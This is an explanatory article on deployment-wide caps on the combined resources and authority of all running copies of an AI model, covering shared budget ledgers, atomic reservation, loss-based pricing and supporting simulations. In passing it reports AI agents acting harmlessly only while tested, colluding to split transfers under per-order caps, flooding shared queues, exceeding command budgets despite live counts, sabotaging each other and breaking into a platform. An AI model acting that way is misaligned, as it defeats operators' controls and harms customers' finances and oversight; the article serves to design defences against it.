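# Deployment-wide caps on the total authority and resources of an AI model

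## What a deployment-wide cap is and why per-agent limits do not provide one

A deployment-wide cap limits what all the running copies of an AI model can do or use in total, no matter who runs them. It might cover the computing power they use, the money they spend, or the number of actions they take outside their own workspace, such as sending a message or changing a company's records. Proposals for enforcing one include shared budgets that every copy draws on, registries of which copies are running and for whom, and rules that stop copies of a single model from carrying out every step of a sensitive task.

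The reason for such a cap is that one model can run as thousands or millions of copies at once. Even if a company gives each copy only modest permissions that any manager would approve without hesitation, the copies' combined permissions can exceed what anyone would knowingly give one employee or contractor.

### Models, instances, agents and fleets

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system responds to any input. The developer is the organisation that produces the model by training it and offers it to others. Training happens once and costs far more than running a copy of the model. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives typical figures of tens of thousands of processors to train a leading model and a few dozen to run a copy.

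An instance is one running copy of a model. It has the same weights as every other instance of that model and differs only in its task and its context, meaning the text and files it is working from. One loaded set of weights can serve many conversations at the same time, so instances usually outnumber the sets of chips that run them. An instance becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it act, for example by making payments, sending messages or running code. The customer is the person or organisation that runs agents on a developer's model and grants them their permissions. A fleet is all the agents that work for one operator or purpose. A bank with 400 agents processing invoices is a customer with a fleet of 400. Other instances of the same model may be running at the same time in a hospital and a games studio, and a deployment-wide cap would have to cover all of them.

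Authority and resources combine differently across a fleet of agents. Authority is the set of actions an agent has permission to take, while resources are quantities it can use up, such as compute and money. Resource use adds up, so if agent *i* uses an amount uᵢ, the fleet uses u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The fleet's authority is the union of its agents' permissions. If a thousand agents all have permission to read the same customer database, together they can read no more of it than one of them could. But an agent that may open supplier accounts and another that may approve supplier payments can together invent a supplier and pay it, which neither could do alone.

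*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a harmless example of pooling. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts figures from the filings, another runs code to analyse them, and a coordinating agent writes up the result. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

A cap on resources is a number, while a cap on authority is a list of combinations of permissions that copies of one model must not hold between them. Everyday permissions often include both an action and a quantity, as in "may issue refunds of up to $50 a day". If a permission has no stated quantity, anyone adding up the fleet's exposure has to treat the quantity as unlimited.

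### What a per-agent limit guarantees

A per-agent limit applies to each agent separately. If each of *n* agents may use at most *b*, the lowest guaranteed ceiling on their total is *n* × *b*, because they may all use their full allowance on the same day. Fixing *b* therefore doesn't cap the total unless *n* is also limited. For any total limit C, a fleet of more than C/*b* agents can exceed it while every agent stays within its own limit. Exceeding a total limit in this way is called overdrawing.

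If 100,000 instances can each spend $100 a day, an amount a firm might let a junior employee charge to a card without a signature, the fleet can spend up to $10 million a day, or about $3.65 billion a year. If the owner can afford only $1 million a day, cutting each allowance to $10 would keep the fleet within that limit. But an agent that needs a $40 part then couldn't buy it, even on a day when most of the other allowances go unspent. And if the fleet grew to 200,000, it could spend $2 million a day anyway.

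Here *n* is the number of agents that draw an allowance during the day, which can be much larger than the number running at any one time. If a new instance with a fresh $100 replaces each of the 100,000 instances every hour, 2.4 million agents draw allowances that day and the ceiling is $240 million. An agent with permission to start other agents can raise *n* without any human decision.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, describes a version of this problem when considering whether regulators could limit the computation an agent uses while running. Several parties may run the same agent in parallel without knowing of one another, and the chance that at least one copy finds a solution that breaks a critical constraint rises with the number of copies. A single run is also hard to define, since an agent can store its results for another to use later. Osogami instead proposes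 limiting how many steps an agent may take autonomously. That would restrain each agent, but *n* agents allowed T steps each could still take *n* × T steps in total.

Fleets rarely come near their ceiling, because on an ordinary day agents need different things at different times. An operator who plans for the average will usually be right, except on a day when one event gives every agent the same reason to act. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated such an event for a fleet of purchasing agents, all within their individual limits. The fleet was safe with ten agents but reached 2.4 times its owner's risk limit with fifty and 48 times with a thousand.

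### How large the number of agents is

Hardware keeps *n* finite. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", counting only work that AI could then do. Epoch AI took the roughly 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day and divided them by the number of tokens equivalent to a human working day. This gave 80 million workers when that number was based on human thinking speed, and 2.4 to 24 million when it was based on the tokens GPT-5 used for software tasks of known length. The combined estimate has a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, so it is useful mainly as an order of magnitude. It is also more than a year old, and OpenAI's spending on compute had roughly doubled in the year before it.

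The number can also fall. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, notes that a developer can serve fewer copies at once if models come to need more computation per request. In both cases, *n* depends on what hardware the developer has bought and how the developer uses it. The limit this hardware sets changes with each new data centre, and nobody chose it with safety in mind.

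Single fleets have also grown quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher's direction. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The second run used about 2 billion output tokens, or 2 million per agent, compared with roughly 6 billion in the first.

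This was a large fleet with very little authority. Each agent worked in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) without internet access, and could reach only a shared code repository, a shared database and the model itself. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. Each agent's allowance *b* for payments or messages to outsiders was zero, so the total for all 1,000 agents was also zero. Most commercial fleets cannot work this way, because customers want agents for their effects on the outside world.

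The number of copies also does not translate directly into power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, calls it an inadequate measure of effective capability because copies need energy and memory, often need local information and permissions, and may coordinate badly. This is a good reason to cap what the copies use and do rather than how many there are.

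### The levels at which a total can be taken

A sum needs a boundary, and there are at least five places to draw one.

| Level | What the total covers | Who could add it up |
|---|---|---|
| Task | All agents on one job, such as a single insurance claim | The software that starts the agents |
| Workflow | All the jobs in one process, such as a month of claims | The team in charge of the process |
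| Customer | Everything one person or organisation runs | The customer; the developer, for use of the model only |
| Developer | All instances of a model, across all customers | The developer, for use of the model; no single party, for actions in customers' own systems |
| Industry | The models of all developers | No single party |

As with agents, a limit on each unit at one level caps the total at the next level up only at that limit times the number of units. If each of a developer's *m* customers may spend B, together they may spend *m* × B.

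Most existing limits apply to a single customer or to part of one. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the developer's published rules for programmatic access to its models, sets a monthly spending cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for each customer organisation, depending on its tier, with no standard cap for organisations on custom terms. A customer can set lower limits for individual workspaces, and the organisation's limit still holds if the workspace limits add up to more. The organisation's cap is therefore a real total, but only for that organisation. Five hundred customers at the $200,000 tier could spend $100 million in a month without any of them reaching a limit. The caps also count only the price of using the model, so a payment that an agent makes from its customer's bank account does not count towards them. *Usage limits*, from the French developer Mistral, applies both spending caps and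 rate limits at a lower level, to each workspace.

For billing, it makes sense to stop at per-customer limits. Customers are separate businesses that pay their own bills, and one customer's overspending is no reason to cut off another. A total across customers matters only if their agents are likely to go wrong together.

### Why copies go wrong together

Suppose that each of the 100,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance, on any given day, of misspending its whole $100. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents misspend on a typical day, and the loss stays close to $10,000. If the agents fail only through a common cause that affects all of them at once, they lose nothing on about 999 days in a thousand and $10 million on the other. The average daily loss is the same in both cases, but only a common cause could realistically push the loss to the ceiling of *n* × *b*, and a reserve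 fund sized for the average would cover just 0.1% of that loss.

Copies of one model share the same weights, so a harmful disposition that goes undetected before release will be present in every copy. Developers have no reliable way to inspect a model's motives before releasing it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that interpretability, the effort to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, cannot yet replace tests of behaviour. Osogami notes that these tests can also miss harmful dispositions, because an agent may recognise a test and act harmlessly until it is over. A limit on the copies' total authority and resources does not depend on knowing the model's motives. It holds for well-meaning and ill-meaning copies alike, provided it is implemented in software that the copies cannot alter.

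Experiments support the premise that copies act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as "low variance", meaning that they make similar choices in similar contexts, even when the range of possible choices is huge. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents shared a job queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

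In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small open model bet on two-choice questions and measured the correlation ρ between the copies' errors. A standard formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), converts that correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. With ρ at about 0.70, ten copies were equivalent to roughly 1.4 forecasters, and forty copies were hardly better because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. Different models of similar size had a correlation of about 0.40. These were small models answering trick questions, and a shared mistake about a common misconception is weak evidence about shared motives. The experiment does show that extra copies of a model add little independent judgement, so an operator cannot count on some of them to hold back when the others err.

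Differences in context make agents behave less alike. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its trials, because their histories will differ and they will not all run on one company's models. In one of its experiments, three instances of the same model received conflicting instructions about which language to rewrite a program in, and they began sabotaging one another. Sharing weights therefore does not by itself make copies cooperate. But agents can overdraw resources without cooperating. The agents that flooded the queue did so without a common plan, because each responded the same way to the same situation.

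Instances can also share a context. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws on a year of cases, including the break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to argue that when circumstances lead one instance to pursue harmful goals, others are likely to follow. Many agents work in the same code base or read the same websites, and something in that shared environment could affect them all at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk for customers. A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it.

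It is less clear whether a cap should cover models from more than one developer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The study leaves open whether this holds outside financial markets. If it does, a cap on each developer's total would miss part of the shared risk, and would miss more of it as models improved.

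### Where the idea comes from

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025, set out several of the ideas behind such caps. Tomašev and colleagues examine what they call patchwork AGI, the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. They mention that the agents may be copies of one base model, which they count among the network's advantages in coordinating. They propose confining agents to a supervised market with its own rules, including a requirement that every agent have a verified identity tied to a legal owner.

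Two of the proposed rules concern totals. The first, dynamic capability caps, would use automated monitoring to watch for warning signs such as a few agents monopolising compute, an agent creating new agents at an unusual rate, or a sudden jump in success on benchmark tasks. If a threshold were crossed, the agents concerned could be quarantined and given strict resource quotas. The second, a set of "anti-agent-monopoly measures", would keep any agent, owner or group of agents from gathering an outsized share of power and compute. Supervisors would inspect any that seemed to be seeking power, and taxes would discourage excessive accumulation. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want the trigger conditions to change over time and stay hidden from the agents.

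The paper doesn't test these proposals experimentally, gives no figure for any threshold or quota, and acknowledges that many of its measures do not yet exist in practice. The quotas are also narrower than a deployment-wide cap because they take effect only after monitoring has singled out an agent or a group. One of the main ways the paper suggests finding such groups is to look for dense patterns of interaction. A hundred thousand instances that work for different customers and never exchange a message would form no such pattern, even if they all spent their $100 at once.

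## How a shared ledger enforces one budget on many agents

A hundred thousand agents can share one account even if they never exchange messages. If every action that spends from the budget must first be approved against that account, nobody needs to work out which agents belong to the same group. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe such an account in detail for the purchasing fleet that overdrew in the previous section. They think an operating system should manage it, as it already divides memory and processor time among competing programs.

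The account adds up the loss likely to remain after cancellations, refunds and other attempts at recovery. A draft order that someone cancels leaves no loss, while a signed long-term contract may cost its full price. Counting actions would treat the two as equal, as would adding up their face values if both were for the same amount.

### From proposal to payment

An agent in this design cannot pay a supplier directly. It proposes the payment to a runtime, which is software that carries out the agents' tool calls and that the agents do not control. The runtime classifies the action, looks up the charge for it, and then checks every ledger that the action falls under. The purchasing example has three ledgers, one for the agent, one for the agent's workflow and one for the customer that owns both.

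Each ledger holds two sums. Committed charges belong to actions that have gone through, and reserved charges to actions that the runtime has approved but that are still under way. For a budget B and a new charge c, the runtime lets the action proceed only if

reserved + committed + c ≤ B

on every ledger along the path. If any of them lacks room, the runtime blocks the action and leaves all three as they were. If they all have room, it adds c to the reserved sum on each.

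When a payment goes through, the runtime confirms the reservation and moves c from reserved to committed. If the payment fails or the agent drops the plan, the runtime cancels the reservation, making the room available again. A successful refund also restores room. The budget covers a fixed period, such as a trading day, and then resets.

Suppose the customer's budget for the day is $250,000 and its ledger already shows $200,000 committed and $15,000 reserved, a total of $215,000. Each order is charged at 52% of its price, as in the paper's simulation. Three agents each propose one order. All three orders are under the $50,000 limit for a single order and fit easily within the budgets on the agents' own ledgers and the workflow's.

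| Order | Price | Charge | Customer's ledger before | With the charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $30,000 | $15,600 | $215,000 | $230,600 | Reserved |
| Second | $25,000 | $13,000 | $230,600 | $243,600 | Reserved |
| Third | $20,000 | $10,400 | $243,600 | $254,000 | Blocked |

The third order is the smallest, and it is blocked only because it came last. The ledger has $6,400 of room left, so an order of up to about $12,300 would still pass. If the first supplier is out of stock, the runtime cancels that reservation, the total drops to $228,000, and the third agent can place its order.

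### Why checking and reserving must be one step

The runtime must check a charge against the cap and reserve it in one atomic step, meaning that nothing can come between the two. Suppose the ledger stands at $243,600 and two agents each propose an action with a charge of $6,000. If the runtime checks both before it records either, each check gives a total of $249,600 and passes, but the ledger ends up at $255,600, which is over the cap.

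Real agent software has this fault. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 110 reports about budgets from the public issue trackers of agent projects. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, and Khan traced 11 of the 110 to the way a parent agent hands work to several others. When Khan reproduced the fault, a version in which agents shared a budget without proper locking overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled simultaneous requests correctly, including an ordinary counter behind a lock, did not overspend in any run. Khan chose the projects partly because they had such problems, so the reports cannot show how common overruns are. The test is more informative because it shows that whether a shared budget holds depends on a few lines of standard code.

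Cycles, an interface for budget ledgers that runcycles published in 2026, has separate requests for checking a budget and reserving part of it. A check shows whether an action would fit the budget but sets nothing aside, and the specification requires programs that need protection from simultaneous use to make a reservation. A reservation covers every level that has a budget, from the customer down to the agent and its tools.

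Crashes are harder to handle. If the runtime fails after sending a payment but before receiving confirmation, it cannot determine whether the payment went through. Cancelling the reservation might leave a real payment uncounted, and resending the payment might pay the supplier twice. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) built a runtime that records each action and reserves the budget for it before acting. After a crash, it marks the outcome as unknown and never blindly repeats the call.

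In Cycles, by contrast, reservations expire, so that a crashed program does not lock up money that others could use. The lifetime suggested in its guidance is 10 to 30 seconds. But the server rejects a confirmation that arrives after the expiry and a short grace period. A slow payment could therefore go through after the money reserved for it has returned to the shared budget, and someone would have to record the payment another way.

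The final cost can also exceed the reservation. Cycles lets the operator choose what happens then, and one option is to allow a small overdraw and record it as a debt. Once the debt passes a set limit, the server rejects all new reservations until someone pays it down. Larger reservations make overdraws less likely, but they tie up money that the agents don't spend. Khan's default method for estimating the price of a model call reserved four to six times the real cost, so a firm running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each could tie up $3,000 a day to spend $500.

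### The purchasing simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their design on a simulated trading day of 1,000 time steps. Each of fifty agents managed one product line, with a $50,000 cap per order and a limit on how often it could buy. The customer was willing to lose $250,000 in total. In an ordinary step, an agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order, at a median price of about $15,000. Then a supplier's price alert reached all fifty agents, and for 50 steps the chance rose to 1 in 20. On average, this produces about 125 orders during the alert and 24 in the rest of the day.

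They ran the day 300 times under each set of controls. With only the per-agent checks, the fleet overdrew in all 300 runs and lost an average of about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the ledger, it overdrew in none of them, so the chance of an overdraw is below 1.3% at 95% confidence.

Under per-agent checks, losses grew almost exactly in proportion to the fleet, at about $12,000 per agent. They rose from 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents to 48 times with 1,000. At that rate, a fleet of about 21 agents would reach the tolerance on an average day. This follows from the set-up, which adds agents while holding the tolerance fixed. An owner who ran twenty times as many agents would probably accept a larger loss, which would make the multiple smaller. More usefully, the ledger kept losses near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size, without anyone having to adjust each agent's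 limit as the fleet grew.

The figure of 0.48 arises because the charge for each order is higher than the average loss. In the simulation, a company recovers 75% of an order's price on average, so the mean loss is 25%. The charge is 52% of the price, a level that the loss on a single order stays below 95% of the time. A full ledger of $250,000 in charges therefore represents about $481,000 of orders. The mean loss on those orders is about $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance.

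About half the tolerance is thus a safety margin. It works because recoveries in the basic simulation are independent, so good outcomes offset bad ones and the total stays near the average. The margin could vanish if the event that made all the agents buy also made all their purchases harder to undo. This is one of the pricing problems the paper leaves open.

### Splitting orders and reacting to losses

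An agent can evade a per-order cap by splitting a large transfer into small ones. It can move $1.5 million, for example, in thirty transfers of $50,000 or three hundred of $5,000. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler added a group of colluding agents that did this, the per-agent checks let the whole sum through and total losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through $459,000, however finely the agents split the transfer. The charge is a fixed share of the price, so thirty small transfers together use as much of the budget as one large one.

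The attack still does damage. The charges on $459,000 come to about $239,000, nearly the day's entire budget, so the colluding agents get less than a third of what they wanted but leave almost nothing for everyone else. A rule that limited each principal to 5% of the budget cut the attackers' total to $200,000.

Another option is a circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once losses reach the tolerance. It is simpler than a ledger because nobody has to price an action in advance. When every loss was known immediately, total losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses took 50 steps to appear, the total reached 2.2 times the tolerance, barely below the 2.4 times reached with no shared control. The alert lasted only 50 steps, so most of the buying was over by the time the breaker tripped. A company often learns of a bad purchase days or weeks later, while an agent can place its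 orders in minutes.

Breakers are useful when losses show up quickly and each one is small. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill for model use. A stop condition checked once an hour would have saved most of that money.

### What the budget costs in refused work

The simulation also measured how much work got through, because a ledger that blocked everything would never overdraw. With the budget equal to the tolerance, the runtime approved all routine orders before the alert and 14% of the orders triggered by the alert. With half that budget, it still approved 93% of routine orders.

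The ledger therefore refuses mostly orders from the burst, though some of those may have been good. Each agent had a sound reason to buy when the price alert arrived. The company might have wanted the ten most urgent purchases, but the ledger serves requests in order of arrival. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest demoting low-value requests as the budget runs down, though this requires someone to rank them.

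A second drawback is that the ledger is full after the alert, so routine orders fail until the next period begins. A larger budget would help, but setting it at twice the owner's tolerance would leave almost no margin. Losses average about half the budget, so the average loss would be about 0.96 times the tolerance, and up to a third of runs overdrew at that setting.

Two additions recovered most of the lost work without raising the budget:

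- **Sub-budgets for workflows.** When one workflow misbehaved and all of them shared a single flat ledger, its neighbour completed only 48% of its work. Workflow ledgers with a sub-budget of 60% of the customer's total raised that to 89%. Sub-budgets can add up to more than the total, because the customer's own ledger still applies.
- **Rate-limited re-authorisation.** An approving authority could let through up to 50 blocked actions per period. This brought the work completed after the alert back to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure. The charges go to a separate account, so the ordinary budget stays the same and the record shows who accepted the extra risk.

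The limit of 50 matters because agents could get around the budget through an authority that can approve everything. The limit also affects how to read the results, since the simulation counts an overdraw only when nobody approved the excess. Here, another $75,000 on top of the usual loss of about $120,000 would still leave the customer within its tolerance.

The length of the budget period is also a choice. Short periods limit bursts, but an attacker can wait for the reset. When the attackers spread their transfers over three periods, a budget that reset each period let through 72% of the total. A single ledger across all three periods, at 1.5 times the tolerance, was no better because it either shut the fleet down or made no difference.

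A budget can also refill gradually. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies this to authority, deducting from the budget for as long as agents hold extra permissions. The budget refills at a rate r up to a capacity β, so the most that agents can use over a time T is β + rT. When the budget reaches zero, the system revokes every extra permission. It deducts more for repeated requests, even if the earlier ones failed, so a stuck or manipulated agent that keeps asking runs out of budget quickly. If the budget cannot cover a request, the system passes the request to the owner.

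### A shared budget with real agents

Simulated purchasing agents follow a fixed probability, but language models can read a budget and plan around it, so telling them how much is left might be enough to keep them within it. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested this with teams of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier), all running GPT-6 Sol. In one task, each team could run 20 commands in total.

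Without enforcement, the teams broke the limit in all five runs, issuing between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them a live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. When the software kept the count and rejected any command after the twentieth, all five runs stopped at exactly 20, though in one the agents tried 32 more times. The blocked teams made about as much progress on the task as the others, with average scores of 0.874 and 0.860, so much of the extra activity seems to have achieved little.

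Five runs per condition is a small sample, and running commands in a test has lower stakes than buying goods. Still, these agents exceeded their budget even though they had a common goal, an exact count and another agent assigned to check the work. An operator who puts the remaining budget in each agent's instructions can expect less waste, but no guarantee that the agents will stay within the budget.

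In an earlier round of the same study, Heng's guard made no difference in 27 runs. An audit found that it had been counting entries in an internal record that the task already limited. The guard kept those entries within budget but didn't count real commands, and the teams issued up to 67 of them against a limit of 20.

Heng also tried fixed quotas, with 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier. The quotas prevented every overrun, and four of five runs passed the task in full, compared with two of five under the shared count. The comparison is not quite fair, because the runs with the shared count also had to clear an extra approval check, but it suggests that a small team with predictable needs may not require a shared ledger. However, splitting the $250,000 budget evenly among a larger fleet of fifty purchasing agents would give each one $5,000 of charges, enough to pay for an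 order of about $9,600. The median order was $15,000, so most purchases would fail on an ordinary day.

### Agents that start other agents

Fixed quotas also fail when agents can create new agents that each get their own allowance. A ledger avoids this if it charges a new agent's actions to the principal that started it.

One way to enforce a shared budget is to divide it whenever an agent delegates work. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents that work together, an agent that hands over a task also hands over part of its own allowance. An agent with $100 that gives two helpers $30 each has $40 left, and adding more helpers cannot raise the total above $100. An agent with a limit also cannot create a helper without one. Ye and Tan use the same principle and report no breaches in their delegation tests. Small mistakes can still break the limit. An early version of *Concordat*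 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could give a helper minus $50 and end up with $150.

The other option is to let all of an owner's agents share one balance. *Elastic Least Privilege* does this by attaching the budget to the credentials that descend from the owner, so adding agents doesn't increase the budget. Sharing wastes less because a busy agent can use what an idle one leaves, but it lets one faulty agent spend everything, which dividing the budget would prevent.

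### A budget for rule violations

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a fleet-wide budget for the expected number of policy violations, which is harder to add up than money. Before each action, a policy engine uses everything the agent has done so far in the task to estimate how likely the next step is to break each of the organisation's rules. For example, a database query and an email are each harmless on their own, but an email to an outsider just after a query about customers may be a leak.

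If rule j gives a probability πⱼ, the engine combines them as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

so that two rules with probabilities of 10% and 20% give a combined risk of 28%. The engine can then let the step proceed, pause it for review or stop the task. Across the fleet, the sum of the final scores must on average stay within a budget B. With B = 0.1, the organisation accepts an expected one-tenth of a violating task at any moment.

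A limit on the expected number of violations covers harms that a ledger of purchases would miss, but it is a weaker cap on the total. It does little to limit how many violations happen on the worst day, because a common cause can make many agents fail at once without changing the average. A thousand agents that each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a violation would stay within the budget of 0.1 even if they could all fail together. The purchasing ledger would at least stop such a burst partway.

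Kaptein and colleagues also leave the organisation to decide which tasks to stop once the budget runs out, and they report no experiments. In the product they describe, from a company where two of them work, the scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet matched to real violation rates, so their sum is not an expected number of violations. The shared record can also lag behind events when many agents act at once, which is when a fleet is most likely to exceed its budget.

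### What the ledger has to trust

A shared ledger can count only the actions reported to it. The purchasing simulation assumes that every order passes through the runtime, but a real customer may have agents from several vendors, some calling tools through code and others clicking through ordinary apps. In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a checkpoint for such mixed fleets. It translates each proposed action into a common record of who is acting, on what and with what content, then applies the same rules to every action before it takes effect.

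On a public set of 1,220 recorded agent actions, the checkpoint caught 96.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly interfered with 2% of the safe ones. On a live Android system, it blocked only 82.5% of attacks. Its simplest rules took under half a millisecond, fast enough to check every action. The guarantee covers only actions routed through the checkpoint, which cannot detect an app that an agent reaches some other way.

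*OpenAgentFlow* keeps no running total. It tracks what happens within a session, so it can detect when a phone number from one agent's contact search appears in another agent's email. But if fifty agents in fifty sessions each placed an acceptable order, the checkpoint would pass them all, even if together they exceeded the budget. The checkpoint does give a ledger a single place to record actions, in the same format, by agents from different makers. A ledger there would depend only on the checkpoint's record of what each agent was about to do, not on its classification of actions as safe or unsafe.

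Mohammadi and Bindschaedler list four further conditions. The runtime must identify with certainty which principal is acting, or one workflow could use another's budget. Every ledger must show the same up-to-date balance to everyone who checks it, which is easy on one computer and much harder across several. Repeating a message must have no effect, so that a confirmation sent twice counts once. The charges must come from a source that the agents cannot influence.

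To meet the last condition, the runtime classifies each action itself, based on which tool made the call, where the call is going, and later the receipt that shows what happened. An agent can request a final transfer but cannot label it refundable. If the runtime cannot identify an action, it applies the highest charge that might fit. Cycles is less strict, since the program that requests a reservation supplies both the estimate and the final amount. That is safe if the program is a trusted wrapper around the agent, but not if the agent can write those numbers itself, because it then decides how much it is charged.

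A ledger is also a single point of failure. When it fails, the operator must either halt every agent or let them all act without a budget. Kaptein and colleagues face the same choice with their policy engine, and argue that halting is the only acceptable default where regulations require guarantees.

All the evidence for the purchasing ledger comes from simulation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also timed the accounting on its own and found that reserving and confirming a charge on three ledgers took 2.6 millionths of a second on one machine, in memory, with nothing saved in case of a crash. The simulation left out refunds, which probably makes the ledger look more restrictive than it would be. The simulation also makes the ledger look safer, because the charges came from the same formula that generated the losses. A real runtime would have to estimate them. The ledger guarantees that the charges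 will not exceed the budget, but the losses stay within the tolerance only if the charges are high enough.

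## How to price compute, money and external actions in one budget

People have to decide what the budget counts before they can judge whether a charge is high enough. The main candidates are compute, money, the number of external actions, and the loss that remains after every attempt to undo an action. The same agent's work can look very different under each measure, as these invented figures for a purchasing agent show.

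| Action | Tokens | Money paid out | External actions | Loss after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researches suppliers all day, contacts nobody | 50 million | $500 in model fees | 0 | $500 |
| Enters a $30,000 draft order with a supplier, then cancels it | 2,000 | $0 | 1 | $0 |
| Places a $30,000 order | 2,000 | $30,000 | 1 | $7,500 on average |
| Signs a five-year contract at $30,000 a year | 2,000 | $0 today | 1 | Up to $150,000 |
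| Emails the customer list to an outsider | 2,000 | $0 | 1 | No agreed figure |

### Compute

Compute is the easiest of the four to measure. A developer already counts each customer's tokens for billing, so it can total them across every instance on its own servers. It could enforce a deployment-wide token cap without help from its customers.

But token use is a poor guide to consequences. In the table, a token budget that covers one day of supplier research would also cover signing 25,000 contracts. A cap on compute is useful because it limits how many agents can run and for how long, but a running agent needs very few tokens to do something expensive.

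Token use is also hard to predict, which matters because a ledger has to reserve budget before a step begins. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens it generates, from its external budget, which covers what its actions commit in the world. They replayed each model's recorded runs back to it and asked at each turn how much more the task would take. In all 20 pairings of five models with four tasks, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

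Newer models have overtaken all five and may forecast better, but a runtime that reserves whatever the agent requests still risks reserving too little. For tokens, the runtime can avoid this by setting a maximum length for each reply and reserving that amount. The forecasts are more useful for deciding when to stop a run. Stopping once the model reported that the task was impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

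### Money

Banks and card issuers record every payment, so a customer can meter its own agents' spending exactly, but the model's developer usually can't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents but could not determine whether the financial trades among them were real. It also could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same agent's session.

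Even perfect payment records leave out many effects of a model's actions. A contract signed today may not lead to a payment for months, and a leaked customer list or a deleted database may never lead to one.

### The number of external actions

Counting actions requires no prices, and any checkpoint that the actions pass through can keep the count. A count works well if the actions are all about equally harmful, as with routine changes to a live website. It works badly for a fleet that makes purchases, because purchases vary more in how much harm they can do.

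Suppose that the customer can bear a loss of $250,000 a day, that a signed contract leaves a loss of $50,000, and that a cancelled draft order leaves none. On an ordinary day, nine out of ten actions are drafts, so the average loss per action is $5,000 and a limit of 50 actions seems right. But if all 50 are contracts, the loss is $2.5 million, ten times what the customer can bear. To rule that out, the limit could be no higher than five, but then the fleet would have to stop after five cancelled drafts, even though those drafts caused no loss.

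Real agent traffic is similarly lopsided. Anthropic's researchers had Claude classify the tool calls in their sample, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A count of all tool calls would therefore mostly measure reversible actions.

### Loss that cannot be undone

The fourth unit is the one that the purchasing ledger uses. If an order has price *v* and the company later recovers a fraction *r* of it, the remaining loss is *v*(1 − *r*). Nobody knows *r* when the agent proposes the order, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the charge at a quantile of the possible losses. For a confidence level γ, the charge c is the smallest amount for which

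P(loss after recovery ≤ c) ≥ γ

With γ at 95% and the simulation's recovery rates, c is 0.52*v*, which is the 52% charge from the previous section. The charge is zero if *r* is certain to be 1 and the full price if *r* is certain to be 0.

This unit comes closest to what the owner cares about, but it can't be measured directly, so someone has to estimate the distribution of losses for each type of action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would start from a deliberately high figure in each tool's specification, adjust it by replaying past records, and check it against receipts that show how much money came back. The customer, the maker of the tool or an insurer could do this work. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that builds risk assessment, underwriting and compensation into each transaction. An underwriter that has to pay for losses has reason not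 to set the charge too low.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) measures the loss against a fixed, safer alternative. For a large refund, the alternative is a draft that waits for human approval, and the charge covers the extra loss the agent could cause by paying immediately. If the charge doesn't fit the budget, the runtime carries out the alternative. Chen sorts actions into seven classes by their effects, so that a runtime can apply the same rules to a database deletion and an airline booking. Actions that bind an outside party have their own class because, in Chen's view, no budget can price reversing an obligation to someone else.

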